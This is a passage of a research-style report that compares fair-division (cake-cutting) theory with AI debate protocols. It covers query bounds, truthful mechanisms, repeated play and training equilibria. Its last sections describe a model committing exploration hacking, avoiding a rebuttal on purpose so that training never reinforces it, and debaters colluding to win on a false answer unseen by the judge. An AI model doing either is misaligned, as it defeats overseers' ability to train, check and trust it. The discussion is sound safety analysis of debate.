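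The adversary can succeed only if the referee does not know the shape of the valuations. If the referee knew where the chocolate ends and that each player spreads value evenly within a flavour, the referee could learn both valuations by asking each player one question, and then calculate 5/11.

Unequal shares cause a milder problem: every division eventually ends, but the referee can't guarantee a limit on the number of questions. Brandl and Mackenzie (2025), in *Dividing a Cake for the Irrationally Entitled*, give the example of a will that divides land between a child and a grandchild. The child's share must equal the ratio of the grandchild's share to the child's, which makes it about 0.618, an irrational number. Finite protocols for such cases have existed since 1995, but Brandl and Mackenzie proved that no protocol can guarantee to finish within a fixed number of questions if even one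 share is irrational. Such a limit does exist for dividing a cake among a million people without envy, so by this measure the two heirs' case is harder.

Their proof measures difficulty by how many scaled-down copies of the cake the referee would need to satisfy everyone without asking anything. Two equal shares need two copies worth half each, one for each player. Shares of 2/5 and 3/5 need five copies worth a fifth each. A share of exactly 0.618… can't be made from any finite number of copies. Brandl and Mackenzie extend the measure to what the referee knows after each question.

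Rounding the shares solves the problem. If the child accepts 309/500, or exactly 0.618, a known protocol needs at most 18 questions, and the child gives up a claim to only about 0.00003 of the land's value.

The problem is harder when a resource has both good and bad parts, such as land that includes a polluted site. Farhadi and Hajiaghayi found that, for three or more players, no protocol has a fixed limit on its average number of questions, even if it is allowed to leave some envy and to fail often. An interval worth 1 in total might contain parts worth 101 and −100, so the referee learns little about the parts by asking about the whole.

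### Hidden errors in a debate

The following comparison appears in neither the fair division nor the debate literature. The hidden object in Li and colleagues' lower bound is a set of judgements, whereas in fair division it is a valuation. In one world, Alice's argument is sound and the human judge would agree with her at every end point. In a second world, the judge would disagree with her at a few end points, enough to make her conclusion false. Li and colleagues choose those few from the end points that Bob and the judge are unlikely to ask about.

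They then compare the debate in both worlds, with Alice following the same strategy and everyone making the same random choices. Every message is identical until someone asks about an end point where the answers differ. If nobody does, both worlds get the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

| | Envy-free division | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden information** | Where a player's value lies | Where the judge would disagree |
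| **Difference between the worlds** | Some value moves into another player's piece | Some answers change and reverse the conclusion |
| **Chance that a question reveals it** | At most about 2/n² | On average, at most 1/ρ^d |
| **Questions needed** | Order n² | Order ρ^d |

In both fields, accepting more mistakes reduces the number of questions only roughly in proportion. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker who is right 75% of the time in both worlds still needs at least 32 questions, about half the 63 needed to be right 99% of the time.

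The cake-cutting bounds assume honest players, but Alice may lie. Talking to her doesn't help the checker, because she can say the same things in both worlds.

Both proofs also depend on answers that reveal nothing about each other. Procaccia can add up the questions for different players because Felix's answers contain no information about Dora's tastes. If the referee knew that all the players had the same valuation, one player could finish the division by marking n equal pieces with n − 1 cuts. Li and colleagues similarly assume that each end point is a different question. If ten steps of a proof rested on the same question, one answer would settle all ten.

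The method transfers to debate, but the numbers n log n, n² and n³ don't. They describe how the number of questions grows with the number of players, and a debate always has two. Stromquist's theorem applies only to three or more players. Irrational shares can arise with two, but a judge doesn't divide anything between the debaters, and a designer who wanted Alice to win 61.8% of debates could round the target.

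### Finding an even handicap by bisection

The barrier to exact equality does apply to a contest between two debaters. Suppose a judge wants to find the handicap at which the favourite's chance of winning is exactly one half, and can only ask what that chance is at particular handicaps. However many handicaps the judge tries, an adversary can place the even one between two of them, as with the equitable cut. To find it exactly, the judge must know something more, such as that the chance falls linearly as the handicap increases.

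With bisection, the judge can get the favourite's chance of winning as close to even as they like. Suppose the handicap is extra speaking time of up to 60 minutes, and each minute lowers that chance by at most 2 percentage points. The judge asks about 30 minutes, then about 15 or 45 depending on the answer, and so on. Seven questions narrow the range to less than half a minute, which puts the chance within 1 point of even. Eleven questions bring it within 0.1 points. Getting within ε of even takes on the order of log(1/ε) questions.

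For a cake, the referee has to bisect by value rather than length, because a narrow strip can still be worth a lot to someone. The referee takes the stretch that must contain the equitable cut, halves it at Dora's midpoint, halves what is left at Felix's midpoint, and repeats. Each pair of halvings takes four questions. After 44 questions, the two shares differ by less than 0.001, and after 84 by less than a millionth. Brânzei and Nisan, in *The Query Complexity of Cake Cutting*, prove matching upper and lower bounds for approximately equitable division between two players. They also study divisions into connected pieces that leave at most ε of envy. With any larger group of n players, these require between order log(1/ε) and order n/ε questions.

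These figures assume exact answers. A judge who has to estimate each chance by running trial debates needs about 9,600 debates for each one to get within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, so most of the debates go toward measuring chances near 50%.

Cut and choose needs no search because Dora can mark her own midpoint in one answer. The equitable cut is harder to find because it depends on both players' tastes, and neither knows the other's. If Alice already knows how the favourite's chance changes with the handicap, she can name the even point directly. The judge needs bisection only if nobody in the debate knows this.

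## When players gain by misreporting

Bounds on the number of questions usually assume honest players, but honesty isn't always a player's best strategy. An informed cutter gains by lying about her midpoint, and in the last diminisher protocol a player can gain by lying without knowing anything about the others.

Suppose Dora, Gita, Emil and Felix share the chocolate and vanilla cake. Dora leaves in the first round with the part from 0 to 0.156. The rest is worth 0.844 to Gita, who likes both flavours equally. The advice tells her to trim any piece she values above 0.25 to exactly 0.25. But only three players are left, so she can instead trim to a third of 0.844, which is 0.281. If someone else takes a piece that she values at 0.281 or less, the remaining cake is still worth at least 0.5625 to her, and cut and choose gives her half of that. She is therefore guaranteed 0.281, whereas she gets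 only 0.25 if everyone follows the advice.

In a truthful protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for every player, so no one can gain by misreporting. Theorists have proved that, under broad assumptions, no truthful protocol can also be fair.

### The dictatorship theorem

Brânzei and Miltersen, in *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, proved the harshest of these results. Brânzei (2015), in *Computational Fair Division*, sets out its assumptions:

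- The protocol makes no random choices.
- The referee learns about tastes only through cut and evaluate questions, and the players make every cut.
- The players are "hungry", meaning that every part of the cake is worth something to each of them.
- Everyone hears every answer, and honesty must be a dominant strategy whatever the others say.

With two players, any such protocol gives the whole cake to the same player every time, and with three or more, someone always gets nothing, no matter how many questions the protocol asks.

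Brânzei gives examples that show why the details matter. A referee who may cut the cake without asking anyone can give the left half to Dora and the right half to Felix. This is truthful because nobody's answers affect the outcome, but it is unfair if both love chocolate. With three players, Dora could cut the cake into two equal pieces, Emil could pick one, and Felix could take the other. This is also truthful, since Dora gets nothing however she cuts and so has no reason to lie.

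The proof relies on a player whose strategy rewards the other for lying. In cut and choose, Felix might decide to take the right-hand piece if Dora cuts at 0.9, and otherwise to take the piece he prefers. Dora then does far better by cutting at 0.9 than at her true midpoint, because she gets everything to the left of the cut. Felix's plan may be foolish, but a dominant strategy has to be best against every strategy the other player could use, including foolish ones.

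Brânzei and Miltersen extend this idea to every protocol that gives each player something. They first show that the referee might as well ignore where the cuts fall and use only the reported values. An outcome might give Dora, for example, the middle of three pieces. Players with different tastes could have reported the same values for pieces in different places, with the middle piece covering nearly the whole cake. Felix plans to answer as his counterpart among those players would if Dora makes her first cut where her counterpart would have, and honestly otherwise. By making that false cut, Dora gets nearly everything.

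### Sealed reports of a whole valuation

Felix can reward Dora's lie only because he hears her answer before giving his own. A referee can prevent this by having both players submit their whole valuations at the same time. To make such a report possible, theorists often assume that valuations are piecewise constant, meaning the cake consists of a limited number of stretches and each player spreads value evenly within each one.

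Bu, Song and Tao (2021) proved in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that even then no deterministic mechanism is both truthful and proportional. The result holds even when there are only two players, both value every part of the cake, and the mechanism may leave some cake unallocated.

The players report where the boundaries between flavours are, so they can influence what gets split. If everyone already knew where the chocolate ended, the referee could give each player half of each flavour, and no lie would change anything.

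The proof assumes that a truthful, proportional mechanism exists and examines what it does in six cases. The players are Hana and Ivo. A, B, C and D are quarters of the cake, labelled according to how the mechanism allocates them in cases 1 and 3. "Only" means that everything else is worth a tiny amount.

| Case | Hana values | Ivo values | Hana gets | Ivo gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything equally | Everything equally | A, B | C, D |
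| 2 | Everything equally | Only C and D | A, B | C, D |
| 3 | C and D twice as much as A and B | Only C and D | A, C | B, D |
| 4 | Only A, with C a distant second | Only C and D | A, C | B, D |
| 5 | Everything equally | Only A, C and D | A, B | C, D |
| 6 | Only A, with C a distant second | Only A, C and D | **?** | **?** |

1. In case 1, each player must get half the cake.
2. In case 2, Ivo could report the tastes he had in case 1 and get C and D, so the mechanism must give him both. Hana needs the other half.
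3. In case 3, Hana can't get more than half the cake by length, or she would report these tastes in case 2. The only fair division within that limit gives each player half of A and B together and half of C and D together.
4. In case 4, Hana could report her tastes from case 3 and get her two favourite quarters. The length limit still applies, so she gets exactly those.
5. In case 5, Ivo could report his tastes from case 2 and get C and D. Hana again needs the other half.

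In case 6, the mechanism can't both remove the incentive to lie and give each player a fair share. Hana could claim to value everything equally, as in case 5, and get A and B, so the mechanism must give her nearly all of A. It can't give Ivo much more than half of C and D together, or he would gain in case 4 by reporting his case 6 tastes. That half is worth about a third of the cake to him, so he also needs about half of A to reach a fair share, but Hana must get nearly all of it.

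A slightly smaller guarantee doesn't solve the problem. Bu and colleagues show that no truthful mechanism can guarantee each of two players 48.71% of the cake, though they leave open whether a much lower guarantee is possible. If each player must get one connected piece, *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (Menon and Larson, 2017) shows that no truthful mechanism can be even approximately proportional.

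### Simpler tastes

Honesty and fairness are compatible if the players' tastes are simple enough. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) considers players who each value some parts of the cake equally and don't want the rest. One example is researchers sharing a computer that each can use only at certain times.

For two players, their mechanism gives each player the parts that only that player wants. It then divides the parts that both want so that the players' total lengths are as equal as possible, and discards anything nobody wants. Suppose Dora can use a server from hour 0 to hour 6 of a ten-hour day, and Felix can use it from hour 4 to hour 9. Dora gets hours 0 to 4, Felix gets hours 6 to 9, and the mechanism divides the two shared hours so that each has 4.5 hours in total.

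| Dora's report | Hours she gets | Hours she can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 (honest) | 4.5 | **4.5** |
| 0 to 6 and 9 to 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 to 6 | 4 | 4 |

If Dora claims an extra hour, she loses part of the shared time. If she hides an hour, she gets more of the shared time but loses the hidden hour, because the referee discards it. If the referee had to hand out every hour and gave Dora the unclaimed one, hiding it would leave her with five useful hours. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, 2018) presents a truthful and envy-free mechanism for two players that discards nothing. In this example, it would give Dora's hidden hour to Felix.

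Bu and colleagues found another exception, for players who all value the cake more towards the same end, as advertisers value the top of a web page. Emil and Felix both prefer the vanilla on the right. The mechanism gives Felix the left half of each stretch that he says he values evenly, and Emil gets the rest. If Felix is honest, he gets half the chocolate and half the vanilla, worth 0.5 to him. If he claims to like both flavours equally, he gets the left half of the whole cake, worth 0.3. No lie can get him more than 0.5, because the left half of a stretch is never worth more to him than the right half. Emil's report has no effect, and he always gets at least half of what the whole cake is worth to him.

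### Random divisions

Randomness also makes honesty and fairness compatible. *Truthful Fair Division* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2010) describes a scheme in which each player reports a valuation. The referee then finds a division into n pieces that every player values at exactly 1/n, and hands the pieces out at random. Dora and Felix both value the middle half of their cake, from 0.25 to 0.75, at 0.5, so a coin toss decides who gets the middle and who gets the two ends.

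If Dora lies, the referee may divide the cake differently, but she is equally likely to get either piece, so she still averages 0.5. Lying just makes her result less certain, so she gains from honesty only if she dislikes risk.

A second scheme by Mossel and Tamuz gives Dora a better reason to report honestly. The referee picks a division at random, without looking at the reports, and uses it only if every player's report values their own piece above 1/n. Otherwise, the referee uses the first scheme. Each report works like a vote on an offer that the player can't influence. If the random division gives Dora the chocolate and Felix the vanilla, they accept it by reporting honestly and get 0.8 and 0.7. By lying, Dora could only reject offers that were good for her or accept ones that weren't. Honest players whose tastes differ get more than 1/n on average. Mossel and Tamuz prove that no deterministic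 truthful mechanism can always give such players more than 1/n while giving players with identical tastes exactly 1/n.

The first scheme needs a division that every player considers exactly equal, which may be hard to find. Gasarch, in *Cut and Choose Misc*, describes a version with two moving knives. Dora moves both knives from left to right, keeping the piece between them worth half the cake to her. Felix says "stop" when that piece is also worth half to him, and a coin toss decides who gets it. Gasarch proves that no protocol with a limited number of separate cuts can always produce such an exact division, but shows how to get as close as the players like by cutting the cake into many small pieces.

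Brânzei describes a similar approximation that uses only cut questions, so the dictatorship theorem does not hold when the referee can make random choices. For two players and an error of at most 0.01, the approximation takes about 800 questions.

### Weaker standards than truthfulness

Other researchers keep deterministic protocols and ask for less than full truthfulness. Bu and colleagues require only that any lie that could benefit a player could also leave that player with less than 1/n. Cut and choose meets this standard, but the last diminisher protocol does not, because Gita's lie carried no such risk. Bu and colleagues show that Dubins and Spanier's moving-knife procedure and Even–Paz halving also fail, and they design an envy-free mechanism that meets the standard.

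Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting*, use a standard that rules out only obvious manipulations, meaning lies that give a player a better worst case or a better best case than honesty does. Cut and choose fails this standard because Dora, the cutter, always gets exactly 0.5 if she cuts honestly and might get more if she doesn't.

A small change removes the problem. Dora and Felix can both submit their midpoints in secret, and the referee cuts at the one further left. Whoever submitted it takes the left-hand piece. Dora's worst case is 0.5 if she is honest and lower if she lies. Her best case is nearly the whole cake, because Felix's midpoint might be close to 0, and lying can't improve this best case. Ortega and Segal-Halevi found a proportional mechanism for any number of players in which lying also improves neither a player's worst case nor their best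 case.

Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division*, drop the requirement that players be honest. They assume that players know each other's preferences and that each tries to get as much as possible. In the protocols they study, players only cut and choose, and never report their valuations to the referee. Every such protocol with a fixed limit on the number of steps has an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy at any stage. If the protocol is proportional, each player gets at least about 1/n in that equilibrium, since anyone with less would switch to the strategy that guarantees 1/n.

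They also designed a protocol whose equilibria are exactly the envy-free divisions into connected pieces. Stromquist proved that a referee can't always find such a division by questioning honest players, but players who already know each other's tastes can find one themselves.

### Debaters want to win

None of these impossibility results rules out honest debate. The rest of this comparison is original, except for the model by Kovařík and Carey described below.

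The proof with Hana and Ivo works because the referee doesn't know Hana's tastes, so the mechanism has to keep her honest whatever they are. A judge, however, already knows that Alice wants to win. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for her if she has a sturdy argument for the truth, and the protocol is not a dictatorship.

Knowing what the debaters want also has a drawback. Dora asks for chocolate because she likes it, so the referee learns something from her request. But Alice wants to win whether the right answer is yes or no. The judge needs an oracle because, if the judge could check nothing, Alice could make the same case just as successfully either way, and the judge would learn nothing from it.

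Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* examines how well a debate can work when the judge's attention is limited. In their model, both debaters know every fact about the world. Each names an answer between 0 and 1, then they take turns revealing N facts each. The judge starts with known probabilities and updates them correctly. Each debater's score depends on how much closer their answer is to the judge's final belief than their opponent's. A debate promotes truth if every answer the debaters might give under optimal play is correct.

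This is certain to happen if the answer depends on no more than N facts, because either debater can reveal them all. With even one more fact, the debate can fail badly. Suppose the question is whether a machine passes all ten of its safety checks. It does, but the judge initially gives each check an even chance of passing, and each debater can reveal only five facts. The debater arguing for yes reveals five passes, and the other reveals irrelevant facts. The judge then thinks there is a 1 in 32 chance that the remaining five checks are all passes. Both debaters foresee this, so both answer 3%, although they know the right answer is 100%.

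The debaters in this example give wrong answers because they are predicting what a judge will decide after seeing only half of the relevant evidence. None of them has private preferences or states a false fact.

Kovařík and Carey get better results when each fact is independent evidence for or against a conclusion. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by some number, and each debater reveals their strongest facts first. For example, suppose the odds start even, four facts favour yes by factors of 4, 2, 2 and 2, and two facts favour no by a factor of 4 each.

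| Facts each debater reveals | Evidence for yes | Evidence for no | Judge's belief in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 33% |
| 3 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | **67%** |

The right answer is 67%, and a judge would reach it in a longer debate. But a judge who stops after two facts from each side will wrongly lean toward no, because the evidence for no is a few strong facts, while the evidence for yes is spread over many weak ones.

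They also suggest a warning sign, which is that the judge's final answer depends on who speaks last. The last speaker may have an advantage because the opponent can't reply. If the judge would end at 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, any answer between those numbers is optimal for the debaters, and at least one of those answers must be off by 0.2 or more. A designer can look for this gap by running debates in both orders, but finding no gap doesn't show that the answer is right. With the ten safety checks, the judge ends at 3% in either order, which is 97 points from the truth.

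### Reports that set the terms of a debate

Misreporting becomes a problem again when a designer asks debaters for private information and uses it to set the rules. For example, the designer might ask each debater how skilled it is and give the weaker one extra rebuttals. Handicapping the stronger debater, unlike handicapping the stronger answer, could help the judge, because a difference in skill would otherwise obscure the truth.

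However, every debater wins more often with more rebuttals, whatever its skill. If a false report would get Alice more rebuttals than an honest one, she will make it. Honesty can therefore be a dominant strategy for her only if her report doesn't affect how many she gets. Bob's report can't affect her number either if he is to be honest, because he wins more often when she has fewer. A truthful protocol has to set the handicap without using either debater's report.

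This argument is simpler than the dictatorship theorem and doesn't depend on it. The cake-cutting results apply more directly when debaters need different resources. Suppose Alice and Bob share a server while preparing for a debate, and the designer uses Chen, Lai and colleagues' mechanism to divide the time. Alice can use only the hour from 4 to 5, and Bob can use the hours from 4 to 9. If both report this honestly, Alice gets her hour and Bob gets the other four hours.

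Now suppose Alice claims that she too can use the hours from 4 to 9. Each debater then gets 2.5 hours. If the designer hands out the shared time from the left, Alice still gets the hour she needs, and Bob loses 1.5 hours. The mechanism is truthful for players who care only about their own share, but a debater also gains from the opponent's loss.

The designer of a debate can reward players with points, which these cake-cutting mechanisms cannot do. Suppose the designer wants Alice to do an extra check only if she would do it for a small number of points. If she receives whatever number she reports, she will exaggerate. Instead, the designer can ask her for the fewest points she would accept, then draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the number she reported, she does the check and receives the offer. Otherwise, she does not do the check.

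Suppose the check costs Alice 0.03 points. If she reports 0.05 and the price is 0.04, she misses a gain of 0.01. If she reports 0.01 and the price is 0.02, she must do the check and loses 0.01. She can't do better than report 0.03, because her report decides only whether she accepts an offer, as in Mossel and Tamuz's second scheme. The designer has to supply the points, though. If they came out of Bob's score, Alice would also count his loss as her gain and would understate her cost to be paid more often.

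Confidence is easier to elicit than skill if someone can eventually check the claim. If a designer gives more speaking time to the more confident debater, both will claim to be 99% sure. The designer can discourage this exaggeration by instead scoring the stated probabilities against the outcome, as Barnes and Christiano did.

### Honest reports can be wrong

A debater's honest belief, unlike a player's preferences, can be mistaken. Two copies of a model that learned the same mistake may both honestly report 95% confidence in a false claim. No truthful protocol can correct this error, because both copies are already reporting what they believe.

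Scoring can also lead players to predict the judge instead of reporting their own beliefs. Suppose Alice thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, but she is 90% sure that the judge will call it true. If her score depends on the judge's answer, her best report is 90%. That is an honest prediction of the judge's answer, but a judge who treats it as evidence about the claim will become more confident in a mistake. To elicit the 20%, the designer has to score at least some reports against evidence more reliable than the judge's opinion, and make those scores outweigh the reward for predicting the judge.

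## Repeated play, training and collusion between debaters

A cutter who has never met the chooser can only guess at the chooser's preferences, but each choice reveals something about them that the cutter can use if they play again. Debaters in training play the same game many thousands of times, so a guarantee for a single game may not be enough.

### Finding the chooser's midpoint

*Dueling Over Dessert, Mastering the Art of Repeated Cake Cutting* studies two players who share a new, identical cake each round. Suppose Dora always cuts the chocolate and vanilla cake, and Felix always takes the piece he prefers. Felix's midpoint, the cut at which he values both pieces equally, is at 0.643, but Dora doesn't know this. She starts with her own safe cut, then keeps halving the range in which his midpoint could lie.

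| Round | Dora's cut | Felix takes | Dora gets | Felix gets | His midpoint lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3125 | Right | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.3125 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.656 | Left | 0.138 | 0.519 | 0.3125 and 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.484 | Right | 0.775 | 0.709 | 0.484 and 0.656 |

Dora has 1.413 after three rounds, slightly less than the 1.5 she would have got from three safe cuts. But she now knows that Felix will take the right-hand piece if she cuts at 0.484, which leaves her with 0.775 each time and puts her total ahead of what safe cuts would have given her from the fourth round on.

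She can do better still by continuing the search. The paper measures her success by her Stackelberg regret, the total amount by which she falls short of getting her Stackelberg value (about 0.857 here) in every round. Against a chooser who always takes his favourite piece, her regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. In a million rounds, for example, she can halve the range 20 times and then cut at its left-hand end for the rest of the game, which keeps her regret below 18 points out of a possible 857,000. Felix gets barely more than half the cake in nearly every round.

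### What the chooser gains by hiding

Felix can mislead this search by pretending that his midpoint is at 0.4. Whenever Dora cuts between 0.4 and 0.643, he takes the left piece, although he prefers the right. Each lie lowers his payoff in that round by at most 0.52. After the search, Dora cuts just left of 0.4, and Felix gets 0.76 in every round instead of 0.5.

Tamuz, Vardi and Ziani (2018), in *Non-Exploitable Protocols for Repeated Cake Cutting*, give an example in which a single lie benefits the chooser by the second day. The chooser values the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5 at just under a half and everything to the right of 0.5 at just over a half. He knows that the cutter will cut at 0.5 on the first day and then move the cut by 0.1 towards the side the chooser picked. If he honestly takes the right-hand piece, the cut moves to 0.6 and he gets about 1.1 over the two days. If he takes the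 left-hand piece, the cut moves to 0.4, leaving everything he values on the right, and he gets about 1.5.

A more careful cutter asks each question many times. *Dueling Over Dessert* describes a strategy in which Dora divides the range into six parts she values equally, cuts repeatedly at each of the five points between them, and goes by Felix's majority answer at each point. She then keeps the part in which his answers switch from right to left, plus the parts next to it, and repeats the process. Felix loses a lot of value each time he lies about a cut far from his midpoint, so he can't lie there most of the time without heavy losses.

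Felix loses little by lying near his midpoint, which is why Dora keeps the neighbouring parts. If she cuts at 0.63 and he takes the wrong piece, he loses only 0.036 while she loses 0.704, about twenty times as much.

The paper's bounds depend on how much value Felix is willing to give up in total, compared with taking his better piece every time. If he gives up at most about √T and Dora knows this, she can limit her regret to about T^(3/4), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, and Felix can always force about that much. Her regret per round is then about a tenth of a cake over 10,000 rounds and a hundredth over 100 million. If Dora doesn't know how much he is willing to give up, the best limit she can guarantee is about T/log T, so her regret per round shrinks very slowly.

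Felix can also stop trying to get his favourite piece and instead hold Dora to about half the cake. He divides the cake into √T intervals that he values equally and alternates between left and right separately within each one, according to where she cuts. If he alternated every round regardless of her cut, she would cut at whichever end gave her everything. Over 10,000 rounds, his strategy guarantees him an average of at least 0.49 and limits Dora to 0.54 with the tastes in this example.

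Dora also has a strategy that holds Felix to an average of about half, but the proved limit tightens extremely slowly. With these tastes, it guarantees that he averages no more than 0.6 only after about 10⁸³ rounds.

This changes if Felix has to choose left or right before he sees the cut. If Dora can predict that he will say "right", she cuts at the far right-hand end and keeps the whole cake. He therefore has to be unpredictable. If he tosses a coin, both players get exactly half on average, wherever she cuts. The players can also approach this result without aiming for it. In fictitious play, a simple model of learning, each player makes the best reply to the other's past choices. The paper proves that both players' averages then approach one half, and after 10,000 rounds they are within about 0.063 of it.

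### Cuts imposed from outside

Tamuz and colleagues protect the chooser by changing the rules. In their setting, he may meet a different cutter each day, and every cutter can see his earlier choices. They call a protocol non-exploitable if no cutter can ever be sure which piece he will take, even though he always takes his favourite.

Their protocol divides an interval-shaped cake with three cuts a day. The rules set one cut, and the cutter makes one more on each side of it. The chooser then takes either the first and third of the four slices or the second and fourth. The cutter can always make these two options equal to her by halving each side according to her own valuation.

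On the first day, the imposed cut is at 0.5. Suppose Gita, who likes both flavours equally, cuts at 0.2 and 0.8. Felix can take the slices from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.5 to 0.8, worth 0.54 to him, or the other two, worth 0.46. He takes the first pair.

On the second day, the rules impose a cut at 0.65, in the middle of a slice Felix took. Dora, the new cutter, knows what he chose, but wherever she makes her own two cuts, the cake just to the left of 0.65 ends up in one option and the cake just to the right in the other. Felix's earlier choice is consistent with nearly all of his value lying in either place. The same method works every day, because some interval always lies in every piece he has taken so far, and the next imposed cut goes through the middle of it.

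On a one-dimensional cake, the imposed cuts have to respond to Felix's choices. If a designer fixes their positions in advance, no constant number of cuts a day can protect him indefinitely. On a two-dimensional cake, three cuts a day are again enough, even if their positions are fixed in advance.

This protection only stops Dora from exploiting Felix with certainty. If she knew that most people who chose as he did love vanilla, she could still make a profitable guess. Tamuz and colleagues leave open what happens when players have such partial knowledge.

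### What repeated commitments reveal in debate

Neither paper discusses debate, so applying their results to it is this report's inference. Dora gains from her search because her tastes differ from Felix's. If both had their midpoint at 0.3125, her Stackelberg value would be exactly half and she would gain nothing by studying him. Debaters with opposed payoffs also have no surplus to capture. Repeated play can reveal only a debater's mistakes or habits.

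Suppose that in prover–estimator debate, Bob gives every claim based on a small trial a probability of 0.9, but only 70% of such claims are true. Alice can't tell which ones are false, but after enough debates she learns that betting "too high" gains her 0.2 times the stake on average. Training will push Bob's number down until it reaches 0.7 and her profit disappears. Felix protects himself by being unpredictable, but Bob's best protection is to announce the right number openly. If he varied his number at random between 0.5 and 0.9, he would do worse, because Alice could bet against him each time.

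Habits are more dangerous in Li and colleagues' protocol, where Bob picks a sub-claim at random. Suppose he notices that every claim Alice makes about papers from one journal is false. If he checks only those claims, he will catch her every time until she moves her false claims elsewhere, and then he will never catch her. Random picks are equally likely to catch her in both cases. A rule that makes Bob pick at random therefore protects him, as the imposed cut protects Felix, even if his opponent has studied every earlier game.

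Self-play, in which one model takes both sides, doesn't keep these habits private. Alice may know from the start how Bob will respond and, like a fully informed Dora, not need to search. This is harmless if Bob's strategy is safe even when Alice knows it and she can't predict his random draws. Self-play also makes it less likely that Alice knows something Bob doesn't, which is a danger in prover–estimator debate. But if both copies believe that 90% of small-trial claims are true, neither sees a reason to bet against that number, and training can correct a mistaken estimate only if Alice tries the bet anyway.

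### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

The guarantees of a debate protocol apply to debaters who play well, so a developer needs evidence that training has produced such debaters. UK AISI's 2025 paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes this the first of four claims that a developer would have to defend before using an AI agent for research inside the company. Specifically, the developer would claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could noticeably improve its average score by switching to any other policy (a way of playing all possible debates). One model plays both sides during training.

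The sketch divides the claim into three parts:

- **Good debaters exist.** Some pair of models with realistic computing power is in such an equilibrium. A mathematical proof would support this.
- **Training has settled.** Small changes to either model no longer help. The evidence would be that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable.
- **It has settled in the right place.** The local equilibrium that training found is also an approximate global one.

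The third part is the hardest to support. Suppose Bob wins 40% of debates on some topic and could win 90% with a rebuttal he has never tried. If no small change to the model leads to that rebuttal, his score stays flat and training appears to have finished. As weak evidence that training can find a global equilibrium, the sketch notes that a computer can solve Stackelberg games quickly when someone can list all the strategies in a table. Debate doesn't meet that condition, because nobody can list every way of conducting one.

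A model might also avoid the rebuttal deliberately so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The sketch treats this as the main danger but describes that judgement as mostly a hunch. One proposed test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her score hardly falls, that would suggest exploration hacking is less likely. Another is to let a trusted model make many attempts at each debate and see whether the best ones score higher than the trained model. No known method gives a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and the sketch calls this a major gap.

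An approximate equilibrium may also need to be very close to exact. In the earlier five-level example of prover–estimator debate, the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantees that Alice answers at least 90% of questions correctly only if neither debater can gain more than about 1/205,000 of the final stake by changing strategy. A training curve could easily look flat while a debater could still gain more than that.

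*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) uses regret minimisation, the standard framework for learning repeated games. In a zero-sum game, if both players' average regret approaches zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium. But a developer normally deploys the latest version of a model, not an average of all its versions. For example, two learners playing rock–paper–scissors may each use every move a third of the time in the long run and still be predictable at any given moment.

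Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation that Irving co-founded, wrote in its launch post that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them. According to the post, guarantees of convergence exist for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove results that rely on assumptions about training, and doesn't aim to prove convergence for neural networks.

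The kind of equilibrium affects how much a developer has to assume. Under a Stackelberg guarantee, Bob may have to change his strategy whenever Alice changes hers. Suppose Alice moves her false claims to a new place and Bob needs one round of training to adapt. If the developer updates Alice using debates from before he adapts, training rewards her for lying. The developer can remedy this by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, but this is harder if the debaters share weights, because every update to Bob then changes Alice too.

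The protocol by Li and colleagues gives an honest Alice a dominant strategy if her argument is sturdy, and gives Bob a very nearly dominant one over enough runs, so neither debater has to adapt to the other's strategy. If an ordinary program makes Bob's picks, only Alice has to learn, and the developer no longer needs two learners to reach an equilibrium together.

Training can still fail. In a single run, honesty may raise Alice's chance of winning only slightly, and she may never try the honest argument that would give her that advantage.

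### When the debaters collude

Last diminisher guarantees an honest player a fair share of the cake even if all the others conspire. The referee has no stake in the cake and needs no protection. In a debate, a wrong verdict harms the judge, who isn't a player and has no safe strategy. A false answer from Alice loses if Bob plays well, so the judge's protection depends on him. If he helps Alice instead, neither debater is honest, and a guarantee for honest debaters protects no one.

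Suppose that 17 of Alice's 66 claims about research papers are false, and that Bob deliberately picks one of the 49 true claims instead of picking at random. The judge confirms it and Alice wins. They can repeat this 300 times without Alice losing. A judge who believed that Bob was picking at random would be almost certain that Alice's answer was right.

Collusion in prover–estimator debate can be just as hard to see. For example, Bob could give Alice's false answer a probability of 1 and support it with consistent estimates, and Alice could call every estimate about right. With an opening stake of 1 point, she gains a point and he loses one, as they would if both were honest and her answer were correct. A developer who judged training by Alice's average score would therefore not notice the collusion.

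Opposed payoffs do make such a deal hard to sustain. Bob gives up a point by supporting the false answer, and Alice can't compensate him within the game without losing as much as he gains.

Taking turns doesn't help them either. Suppose a coin toss assigns the sides, and the side with the right answer normally wins 80% of the time. Alice and Bob agree that whoever draws the wrong answer will be allowed to win. Each then wins half of the debates on average, the same as if they played honestly. When Bob draws the right answer, the deal requires him to lose, but if he breaks it, he has an 80% chance of winning. Alice can't punish him later, because he can go back to honest play and still average one half. If Bob cares only about his score, he will therefore break the deal.

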